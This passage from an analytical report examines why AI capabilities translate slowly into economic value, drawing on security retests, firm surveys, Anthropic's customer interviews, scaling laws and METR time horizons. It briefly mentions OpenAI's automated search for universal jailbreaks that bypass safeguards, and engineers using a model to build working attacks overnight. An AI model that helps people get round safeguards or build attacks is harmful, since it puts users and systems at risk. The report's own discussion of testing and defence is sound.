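No published study seems to have filled in all four cells for any of the 2026 results. Adamczewski and Bloom's test holds the method fixed and changes the model, so it fills in only one column. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four systems solved none, which favours the explanation that newer models matter, but two is a small number. According to Epoch AI (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by late October. Bigger budgets, newer models and human help could each account for some of the other 15. The test also requires proofs in Lean, a language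 that a computer can check, so a model that found a correct argument but could not translate it into Lean would get no credit.

In Jenne and colleagues' study, the first model proposed solutions to 82 of the 200 conjectures. A stronger model then proposed solutions to 26 of those left, and a third to another 17. But the later models also saw the earlier attempts and had no web search. Giving the first model two more tries under the same conditions as the later models would have shown how much of the later progress came from the extra attempts.

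*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a test of what is now an older model. A researcher gave GPT-5 the first version of an optimisation paper whose authors had later improved its main result, and asked it to find the improvement. It got about halfway. This was one attempt at one problem, so it gives only a rough idea of the model's ability. Repeating it with the same model in a 2026 scaffold would cost very little.

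The closest thing to a real retest comes from computer security. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, cheap models on software flaws that Anthropic had showcased when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving them only the relevant pieces of code. All eight models recognised a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Results were mixed on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw, with one model tracing the whole problem and another calling the code robust. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a second study with similar findings.

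This looks like an old ability that nobody had used, but the test was much easier than the original task. The small models were given the right piece of code, while Mythos had to find it in a very large program. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the small models also got hints about what to look for. Fort, whose company sells a system for finding such flaws, accepts that the experiment does not show that small models can do the whole job.

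A follow-up test weakens the result further. When Fort gave six of the models a repaired version of the first piece of code, three reported a flaw in every run, and only one gave the right answer every time. A model that reports a flaw in all code will catch every real one, so the eight successes partly reflect a tendency to report flaws whether or not they exist. The models were also chosen for being small and cheap rather than old, so the experiment can't show when models first had the ability.

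### Unwelcome discoveries

People who want to cause harm also look for new uses of AI models, and the theory of sticky information applies to them too. A fraudster knows which lies work on which victims, knowledge that the developer's testers mostly lack. Unlike the programmers who used Claude Code for tasks other than coding, the fraudster has good reason to keep a discovery secret, so the developer may learn of it only from the victims.

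Testing before release therefore cannot produce a complete list of risks, however extensive it is. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", inputs that get around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The company also plans to keep testing after release, and to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that people report (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*). Such a search can find new ways around known safeguards, but it is less suited to discovering harmful uses that nobody thought to guard against.

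More people can also discover new uses as models need less skilled direction. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. Restricting access to the strongest model, as Anthropic did, delays the spread of such abilities, but Fort's results suggest that models anyone can download could already do parts of the work.

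Misuse, like any other use, may be rare even when models make it possible. The security firm VulnCheck, quoted in *Q*, found that the number of known software flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited by attackers grew by 10%. VulnCheck warns that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public, so exploitation may still catch up.

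### The searches nobody hears about

Case histories are a biased sample. Shameem's demonstration spread because it worked, and nobody kept a record of the GPT-3 experiments that produced nonsense that week. Where records exist, the results vary widely by field. *Q* counts 36 newly disclosed flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, by late June 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025, and traces 15 of the 36 to AI. But it found no clear acceleration by August in seven long-running efforts to make computations more efficient, including work on chess programs and matrix multiplication, despite heavy spending on using models for some of them. The difference might reflect what the models are good at, how much people spent, or discoveries that companies kept to themselves.

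Exploring new uses of AI can be worthwhile even if most attempts fail. Suppose that 1,000 employees each spend half an hour trying AI on something new, and 5% of the attempts work. If the staff newsletter reports only the 50 successes, readers will greatly overestimate their own chances. But the firm has found 50 uses in 500 hours, or one every ten hours, so it saves time overall if the average use saves more than ten hours. Colleagues can copy a successful use within minutes, so the firm can benefit even when most of the employees who experimented found nothing.

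## Interviews and surveys: why firms do not use what they know works

A firm that has found a use for AI still has to make it part of ordinary work. Somebody has to approve the use, connect the model to the right records, check its output and answer for its mistakes. Usage logs contain almost nothing about these steps, so researchers have to ask the people who carry them out.

### How many firms and workers use AI

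The main official source for the United States is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% did, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% did. Poleg's chart of the same survey shows a similar pattern in August, with about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest using AI.

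Surveys of workers show much higher AI use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of firms used AI. The 41% figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which academic economists run.

Most of this disagreement comes from what the surveys count. Imagine a town with nine cafés, each with 10 staff, and an insurer with 210. Only the insurer uses AI, and a third of its staff use it. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, 70% of its workers work for a firm that uses AI, and 23% of its workers use AI themselves. Most American firms are small, so a plain count of firms mostly reflects small firms. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of extra questions in the Census survey, weighted firms by employment, the 18% rose to 32%.

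Even 32% is lower than the 41% of workers who report using AI at work. If the two surveys were comparable, at least 9% of workers, or over a fifth of those who use AI at work, would have employers that report not using it. Some of this gap may be real, since staff can use a chatbot without telling anyone. But the surveys cover different people (the Census survey leaves out government and the self-employed), and the manager answering for a business may not count a chatbot as something the business uses.

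Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used it only for emails could truthfully answer no. The question now covers any business function, a change the Federal Reserve (2026) notes beneath its chart of adoption. Anyone who joins the two series will therefore overstate growth. But adoption was already rising under the old question, by 68% in the year to September 2025 according to Allen's calculation.

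About 117,000 firms answered the extra questions, so chance has little effect on these figures. But the survey's sample has about 1.2 million firms, and the National Academies put the response rate at around 10%. The figures could be too high or too low if firms that use AI reply at a different rate from other firms.

None of these figures measures how much people use AI. Of the firms that use it, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions. Among workers, the Real-Time Population Survey found in late 2024 that 23% had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 9% used it every working day. Its economists estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours in August 2024. Those hours have surely grown since, but two in five workers could have been using AI while it assisted only a few of every hundred hours worked.

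### What people at 58 companies described

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) examines what happens after a firm adopts AI. It draws on 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers, trucking companies and startups. The interviewees ranged from executives to ordinary employees and described nearly 300 uses of AI.

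Anthropic sells the product it was asking about. It chose the companies for variety and does not claim that they represent the economy, and a business that had tried Claude and given up was unlikely to be among them. The interviewees also estimated the benefits themselves, and programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. The obstacles they reported are more credible, because a manager who misjudges how many hours a tool saves still knows whether the firm cancelled it.

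Some of the uses were automation directed by management. At one law firm, a developer took less than a week to build an agent for conflict checks, which establish whether a firm already represents someone on the other side of a case. Lawyers could type a request in plain language, and the agent would run the right software. Nobody involved seems to have doubted that the agent worked, but the new process moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who handle the checks. Those staff objected, and the firm went back to the old process (自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper's account of the study).

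Another company had an agent analyse applications before a person reviewed them. Management wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many and planned to cancel over 90% of the next year's new reviewer posts. For the reviewers, the tool's success would mean more work and fewer colleagues, and they resisted. One manager wondered how to motivate people to do twice the work, even if they could, and the company considered offering gift vouchers.

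Other automation failed because no one had asked for it. A Czech summary, AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), describes a law firm whose centrally built automations became "zombie" apps that the intended users hardly used.

Staff who experiment face a different problem, which is making their tools permanent. Claude let people who had never written software build their own. A quality inspector at a chemical plant made a program to monitor filtration rates, and learned only from Claude that it was written in Python. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, of about 100 pieces of AI-built software that Anthropic's researchers could classify, 80% automated work that people had done by hand and 20% replaced existing software. An accountant built a program to verify that employers' pension contributions had reached the right investment funds,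 a job that took 80 hours because the records were spread across dozens of systems. Colleagues liked the prototype, but the firm still needed an outside contractor to build a proper version, and months later nobody was using it.

Employees can also keep a successful experiment secret. One executive found that employees would not reveal how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they gained walking their dogs (虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese summary). Only about 7% of the uses mainly benefited employees, and about 1% gave them more rest. The firm therefore does not learn what its employees know the model can do. Training other staff would help, but the employees best placed to train them have a reason to keep quiet.

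Experiments can also move work onto other people. Interviewees complained of long AI-written messages, including seven pages of instructions sent to an IT department. The sender may spend a minute on a message like this and the reader half an hour, so the sender's AI use looks productive even though the firm loses time.

Interviewees most valued uses that involved reorganising work around AI. Some companies gave one person a whole process that several people used to share. Others moved staff to the steps that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. The main obstacle is a lack of authority. An operations director at a hospitality company pointed out that an individual employee has no power to change how the work is done. An AI subscription can make that employee faster at one step, but the next department's approval will take as long as before.

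Reorganisation also disrupts training. When AI writes the documents that junior lawyers used to learn by drafting, firms have to teach judgement another way. Some now have juniors review the AI's drafts alongside senior colleagues.

The finding about reorganisation is convenient for Anthropic, because it attributes disappointing results to the customer's organisation instead of the product and implies that customers should depend on the product more. Interviewees may also overrate the changes that took the most effort. But the law firm's conflict checks are hard to explain any other way, since the agent's only fault was how it divided the work.

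Of the nearly 300 uses, about 55% raised output or quality and 19% cut costs. Another 19% had produced no business value so far. In about a quarter of those, or roughly 15 uses, checking took up the time saved.

### Why checking costs so much

Anthropic published a chart of how often interviewees mentioned each obstacle, and The Decoder tallied the mentions. Too much AI output to check came first with 49, followed by employee resistance with 43 and the need for expert review and testing with 42. Sceptical customers had 13 mentions and regulation had four. An obstacle can rank high in this count because people like to talk about it, and one that stopped a project completely may have come up only once.

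AI Founders argues that the three leading obstacles all stem from limited human time, and that a better model will only add to the backlog by producing more work to check. That is true if people keep checking everything. Whether they do depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

In an invented example, a clerk takes 60 minutes to compare two leases by hand. A model does it almost instantly, but checking the result takes 50 minutes because the clerk must reread most of both leases. If the result is wrong, the clerk redoes the comparison by hand. With an error rate *p*, checking every result saves an average of 60 − 50 − 60*p* minutes per comparison. The firm could instead check only one comparison in five and send out the rest unread. The table values the clerk's time at $1 a minute and assumes that a check finds every error and that the clerk makes none.

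| Model's error rate | Minutes saved if the clerk checks everything | Minutes saved if the clerk checks one in five | Errors that reach the client | Cost per error above which spot checks don't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | 48 | 16% | about $300 |
| 5% | 7 | 49 | 4% | about $1,100 |
| 0.5% | 10 | 50 | 0.4% | about $10,000 |

If a firm checks everything, making the model 40 times more reliable saves only 12 more minutes. Skipping the checks saves much more time, but a firm can safely do this only if mistakes are very rare or do little harm. A better model therefore saves a law firm little time until it is reliable enough for the firm to relax its checks.

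This also makes checking hard to place among the explanations of slow uptake. It looks like an organisational obstacle, because the firm is short of reviewers, but it also results from the hidden unevenness that Gans describes, since the clerk would not need to read every lease if it were clear which answers were reliable. Anthropic (2025) found the same thing when it surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. They used Claude in about 59% of their work, but more than half could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easier to check than to do.

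Liability makes the last column more important. Rob Hornby, joint head of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". Banks, for example, worry about an agent that uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. If such an agent saved a bank $2 per purchase but made one $30,000 mistake in every 10,000 purchases, the mistakes would cost $3 per purchase, and the bank would be right to stop even though the agent was correct 99.99% of the time. The four mentions of regulation in Anthropic's interviews are consistent with Hornby's claim, because a bank that had cancelled its project would have had no use to describe, and fear of a lawsuit is different from a rule against AI.

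Lack of access to information also limits use, though less visibly. Anthropic's engineers knew things about their team's code that Claude didn't, and explaining them could take longer than doing the job, which one engineer called a "cold start problem". The information needed for the pension checks was recorded, but it was spread across dozens of systems with different owners. A prototype can run on files that the accountant exports by hand, but a permanent tool needs each owner's permission and a connection that keeps working when a system changes.

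Long jobs have all these problems at once, because an error at any step can spoil the result. If errors are independent and each step has a 95% chance of success, all ten steps of a job will succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

One weak step can cause more failures than ten mediocre ones. If a model does nine steps of a job with 99% reliability and one with 50%, it finishes 46% of jobs correctly. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise this only to 50%, while giving the weak step to a person who always gets it right would raise it to 91%. This is the reason for moving staff to the bottleneck, though the job then has to stop and wait for that person.

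The calculation is too pessimistic when a later step reveals an earlier mistake, as when code fails to run and an agent repairs it. It is too optimistic when a person has to find the mistake and doesn't know which step to check.

### A company with few of the usual obstacles

Most of the other obstacles are absent at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Agents first worked more hours than employees that spring, though press accounts differ on whether this happened in March or May. Over the same period, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts.

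Human attention then became the limit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session, the agent would work for 20 minutes, so doubling its speed would save 10 minutes, while halving the wait for people would save 40.

Employees cannot keep up with their agents' output by reading faster. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports estimates of how long one person would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read all of it, since engineers can run tests instead, but finance staff have fewer ways to avoid reading it.

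Employees responded by managing the agents and building tools to monitor them. This "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions. One engineer compared the agents to children who announce with equal urgency that a juice box needs opening and that a finger is bleeding. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

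These figures are a poor forecast for an ordinary firm because Anthropic's staff build the models, get the newest ones first and work under what one of them called "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. Much of their work is programming, where an agent can test its own output. The company also has few old systems, and no outside supplier has to convince its security department that Claude is safe. Conditions in a hospital are the opposite in nearly all these respects.

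The ratio is also less impressive than it looks, because an hour of agent activity isn't worth an hour of a person's work. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. Productive people adopting the tools first therefore can't explain the rise, but other things at the company changed in the same months. Outside researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises their criticism).

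Still, an extreme case can show which obstacle remains when a firm removes the others. Everyone at Anthropic had access to the model, encouragement to use it and knowledge of what it could do, but there were too few people to direct and check it. Other companies may reach the same limit once they have dealt with their own approvals and old software. At the 58 customers, the most common complaint was already that there was too much output to check.

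### Is the delay an overhang, or just how technology spreads?

OpenAI calls the gap between ability and value a capability overhang. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, used the same phrase in a June 2026 talk, arguing that models can do more than people use them for (Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*). If they are right, firms could gain a great deal from today's models without waiting for better ones. The other positions don't predict that these gains can come quickly.

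The INSEAD trial is the best support for the prediction, because startups found more uses for the same models after just hearing how other companies had reorganised. But startups need few approvals. Scott himself doubts that deployment will be quick, and told his audience that the obstacles would not disappear as models grow. He also said that much of what he was doing with coding agents had been impossible the previous November. Firms have had little time to adopt an ability that is seven months old, so some of the overhang at any moment may be ordinary delay.

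Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute how much unused ability there is. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from the building of applications and from adoption by people and institutions. They argue that adoption goes only as fast as organisations, habits and laws change, which takes decades for a major technology, and that it is slowest where errors are dangerous. They also argue that benchmarks overstate usefulness because they test what is easy to measure. For example, a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers spend little of their day answering exam questions.

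Their view predicts that large jumps in benchmark scores will be followed by small changes in use, and that people will spend a growing part of their jobs controlling AI. The Census figures fit the first prediction, since the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% for half a year while the models improved considerably. But a yes-or-no question can't detect deeper use, and the gap in use between OpenAI's heaviest business customers and its typical ones grew much wider in the same months. The rise in meta-work at Anthropic fits the second prediction well. The benchmark argument also has support, because models that matched professionals on most short office tasks still failed most complete freelance projects.

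The speed of change inside Anthropic is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. Within half a year, agents there went from working a minority of the hours to working six times as many hours as employees. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that one software company doesn't represent the whole economy, and that reviewers, lawyers and accountants at Anthropic's customers changed much more slowly with the same product. Both facts are consistent with a few firms changing very fast while the average hardly changes.

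Economic historians have a more specific account of the delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David asked why electric power took so long to make factories more productive. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran through the building, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The gains were much larger when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Factories made this change on a large scale only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power stations opened.

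David's explanation doesn't require the technology to be overrated, since the motor worked all along. It predicts that firms which rebuild their work around AI will gain far more than firms which add the same model to existing work. Anthropic's interviews are consistent with this. Six AI startups in the sample, which had no older way of working to preserve, estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many staff. These are the founders' own guesses, and a comparison of rebuilt and unchanged firms would be more convincing if the firms that rebuilt had been chosen at random.

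The comparison with electricity may overstate how long firms will take to adopt AI. Factory owners often kept their old equipment until it wore out, but a firm can change who approves a contract within a week if the people involved agree. Reviewers may not agree if they expect colleagues to lose their jobs, so the delay could depend more on bargaining than on how long equipment lasts.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a measurement problem in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that redesigns its processes and retrains its staff is investing, but official statistics mostly don't count what that investment creates. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $20 million of services a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI, and sales fall to $18 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%. But if the redesign is worth $3 million,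 the firm's true output that year is $21 million. The next year all 100 return to their normal work and sales reach $23 million. Measured productivity rises by 28%, while true output grows by about 10%. On a graph, the measured figures dip and then rise, roughly like a letter J. After adjusting for uncounted investments tied to computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official measure.

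Only the J-curve predicts that the statistics will understate AI's contribution now and overstate it later, even if the models do not change. Data from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, fit the early part of the curve. According to Peck, Slok found that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms, and concluded that AI has brought those companies no financial return.

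The figures would also be flat if AI were useless to these companies, or if it helped but they used too little of it to matter. The data would favour the J-curve only if they also showed heavy spending on redesign at the firms with flat results. Hornby, who sells help with such transformations, reports an influx of companies that want it, which is mild evidence of that spending. But one personnel executive at a dinner that Axios attended had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had bought. Such spending lowers measured productivity as an investment would, but does not raise it later.

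## Forecasts: why applied ability is hard to predict

A company that signs a three-year contract for AI document review is betting on what models will be able to do in years two and three, whether its staff will notice the new abilities, and whether its clients will allow their use. Forecasters have fairly good methods for predicting narrow measures of ability, but much weaker ones for predicting what staff will learn and what clients will accept.

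### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are among the most accurate forecasts in AI, but they predict a quantity that users never see. Researchers call it the loss, and it measures how badly a model predicts text. They look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average the results over a large body of text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

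L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain at any scale, because text is partly unpredictable.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, which means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric mean). Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes about 100 times the computation, lowers the loss to 1.81 and raises the probability to about 16%. The effect on any particular task is much harder to predict.

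One reason is that a model's average loss can hide a large change in one ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the smaller model gives these answers a probability of 1% and the larger model 99%. The larger model has learned arithmetic, but this lowers its average loss by only about 0.0005, less than half a percent of the total improvement.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if their size and design differ, as long as they learned from the same text. But developers change the text from one generation to the next, and then add reinforcement learning, whose effects the pretraining loss does not measure.

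### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei, Yi Tay and others, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. If useful abilities generally emerge this way, a developer who trains a larger model could be surprised by what it can do.

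Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from the scoring rule. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability.

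| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays low and then climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jump in scores became a smooth curve. With more test questions, they also found that smaller models had been getting some answers entirely right.

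This is a strong argument against the idea that something abrupt happens inside the model. But an accountant needs all five digits to be right, and will still see the tool go from useless to useful within one or two model generations. The smooth curve helps with forecasting only if somebody could have found it beforehand. In arithmetic, counting correct digits is an obvious measure, but nobody knows what the equivalent is for advice on a merger. *Small-Scale Experiments* also cites later work in which better scoring rules reduced the irregularity of progress but did not remove it.

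### How well researchers can predict task scores

OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's results on most of a set of coding problems by extrapolating from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation, according to its technical report on GPT-4 (2023). The same report describes a test of whether models can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse and worse on this test, so extrapolating the trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but it got nearly everything right.

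Surveys of many tasks suggest that the coding result was better than usual. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), some task scores rise steadily as models grow, others level off and a few get worse, so no single formula fits them all. The paper proposes training a neural network to predict the scores from the losses on individual tokens, which are usually averaged together. Across 66 tasks, this method outperformed a standard S-shaped formula by 44% on average, but its errors could still be large if the formula's predictions were poor.

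Some of the error in forecasts comes from the tests. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used small models to predict how a 13-billion-parameter model would do on 30 tasks, and found larger errors on tasks whose scores fluctuate more. Averaging many tasks did not always help, since scores on short-answer trivia were easier to predict than the averages for whole groups of tasks. A firm with one important kind of work may therefore do better to track that work directly than to follow a general index.

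### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids the loss altogether and extrapolates from what finished models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. METR estimates the length where it has no reliable timings.
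2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve (a logistic curve) to the agent's chance of success against task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish much faster. It also doesn't show how likely an agent is to succeed at any particular task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks about that long, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so someone who knows the codebase would need less time for the same work.

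By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes METR's November update, in which GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

People who need a model to succeed more than half the time have to wait longer. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Its odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and suppose their natural logarithm falls by 0.6 each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the odds are 1 and the logarithm is 0. At 80% the odds are 4 and the logarithm is 1.39. Raising the logarithm by 1.39 requires halving the task length 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 times, so the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches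 16 hours after 2.3 doublings, or about nine months.

| Success rate the user needs | Longest suitable task today | Wait until it reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 9 months |
| 90% | 1.3 hours | 15 months |
| 95% | 32 minutes | 20 months |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 31 months |

The real gap can be wider. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a METR report from May 2026 that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. The 80% horizon would have to double three times to reach 12 hours, which would take a year. The bottom row of the table is the least trustworthy, because METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

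### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more robust than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At four months per doubling, an error of that size would shift forecast dates by only about five months.

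An error in the doubling time distorts a forecast more, because it compounds. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That change raises the growth projected over two years from 21-fold to 48-fold. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

A doubling of the time horizon also reflects more improvement at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Yet horizons kept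 doubling at least as fast after they passed 30 minutes, which suggests that the underlying improvement sped up.

By 2026 the tasks were too easy for the best models. METR regards measurements above 16 hours on its earlier set as unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that horizons of several weeks mean much. Most year-long software projects, unlike a single bug fix, can be split into pieces. If an agent can reliably do 80-hour pieces, a team of agents might be able to do projects of any size. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

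For most users, the largest uncertainty is whether the trend applies to their work. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If every field's horizon doubled every four months, a field with a horizon 1,000 times shorter would be ten doublings, or 40 months, behind. METR's November tests included some work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

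Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend misleads even about software and AI research. He compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, ordinary work would be about 20 months behind the benchmark, but Naam finds that the gap is growing.

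Both measurements have weaknesses that could exaggerate the gap. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of ability, and the companies' tasks may include some that nobody could have completed. The tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over may also have become harder. But the combined effect of these weaknesses would have to be large to account for a factor of 33. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, the two models at the top of Epoch's ability index also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, which is further evidence of a gap.

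### Forecasts about occupations

Economists have tried to predict which jobs AI will affect by rating the jobs instead of the models. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had machine learning researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model then extended the labels to 702 occupations using nine O\*NET measures, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. It placed 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

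The ratings were often wrong about which work machines would learn to do first. Frey and Osborne gave waiters a 94% probability of automation, application software developers 4.2% and mathematicians 4.7%. Thirteen years later, models are strongest at software and mathematics, and people still wait tables. The ratings reflected a reasonable belief that originality would be hard to automate. Rating whole occupations also inflated the estimated number of jobs at risk. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) considered the tasks that individual workers reported doing, they put only 9% of American jobs at high risk.

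In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had people and GPT-4 rate work tasks by their exposure to language models. A task counted as exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. About 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. The paper did not predict when, or whether, people would use AI for these tasks.

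The ratings were good at predicting where people might use AI but bad at predicting how much they would use it. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) compared the ratings with Anthropic's logs and found that 97% of Claude use fell on tasks that the raters had considered at least partly feasible. But in computing and mathematical occupations, where AI use is most common, Claude's observed use covered only 33% of tasks, while 94% were theoretically feasible. Including logs from other companies would raise the 33%, though probably not to 94%.

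Surveys of workers also find much less AI use than exposure scores suggest. In July 2026 Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed American adults about common O\*NET work activities and found that about one in five delegated work to AI.

Workers tend to forecast uniform progress, a weakness their forecasts share with the scores. In a survey that Anthropic began in April 2026, over 35% of respondents predicted that AI would be able to do most of their work within a year. People in highly exposed jobs expected about the same increase as people in less exposed ones. Benchmarks and logs give little reason to expect such even gains.

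### The record of dated forecasts

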